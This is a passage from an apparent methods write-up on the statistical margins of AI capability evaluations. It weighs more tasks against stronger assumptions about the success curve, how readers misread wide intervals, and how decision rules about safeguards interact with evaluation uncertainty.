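Correlation within families and the split together widen the margins more than a much looser curvature limit does. Correlation within real families is weaker than assumed here, so the true margins lie between the first row and the others. The last row relies on about 9 to 16 families near two hours, which is few for a normal approximation.

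### When more tasks beat better analysis

At $M=8$, the developer would need about twice as many families to match the margin that 79 families give at $M=2$. Good evidence that the curve bends gently would therefore reduce the margin about as much as doubling the suite. Without such evidence, choosing $M=2$ only hides the uncertainty.

Adding tasks helps most when they match the decision. With 57 independent two-hour tasks, the ordinary margin is ±13 points and requires no assumption about the curve. The margin is only slightly smaller, ±12 points, with 228 tasks spread over all lengths and $M=2$. The two-hour set is suitable only if the developer knows which length matters, because it doesn't measure performance at other lengths. Its tasks should also come from 57 different families, since more versions of an existing task add little.

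Extra attempts at the same tasks help when the estimand is accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Keller and colleagues show that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for this estimand. For a broader population of questions, a statistical model that estimates how much difficulty varies can shorten the interval, but it relies on more assumptions. If the main problem is faulty scoring, evaluators should check a random sample of results before writing more tasks.

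### Intervals that people ignore or misuse

An honest interval can be too wide to be persuasive. If a developer reports that a system's success rate lies between 20% and 77%, many readers will remember only the middle. A developer who dislikes the result could also add an implausible candidate to the union and claim that the evaluation was inconclusive.

Better charts can help with the first problem. Arawjo notes that people treat values inside an error bar as possible and values outside it as impossible, and suggests bars that fade out beyond the 95% limits. The developer should also publish the interval for each assumption next to their union. Readers can then see that the result is ±12 points if the curve bends gently, and that most of the union's extra length comes from allowing for a sudden drop.

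The second problem depends on the decision rule. If a developer must add safeguards only once the lower limit passes the threshold, a vague evaluation helps the developer. If it must add them unless the upper limit is below the threshold, a wide interval can trigger the requirement, so the developer has a reason to pay for more tasks or for evidence about the curve. The second rule will sometimes require safeguards for a harmless system. That seems acceptable when the alternative is releasing a dangerous system because the test was too small, but the people setting the rule should agree on this trade-off before they see the results.
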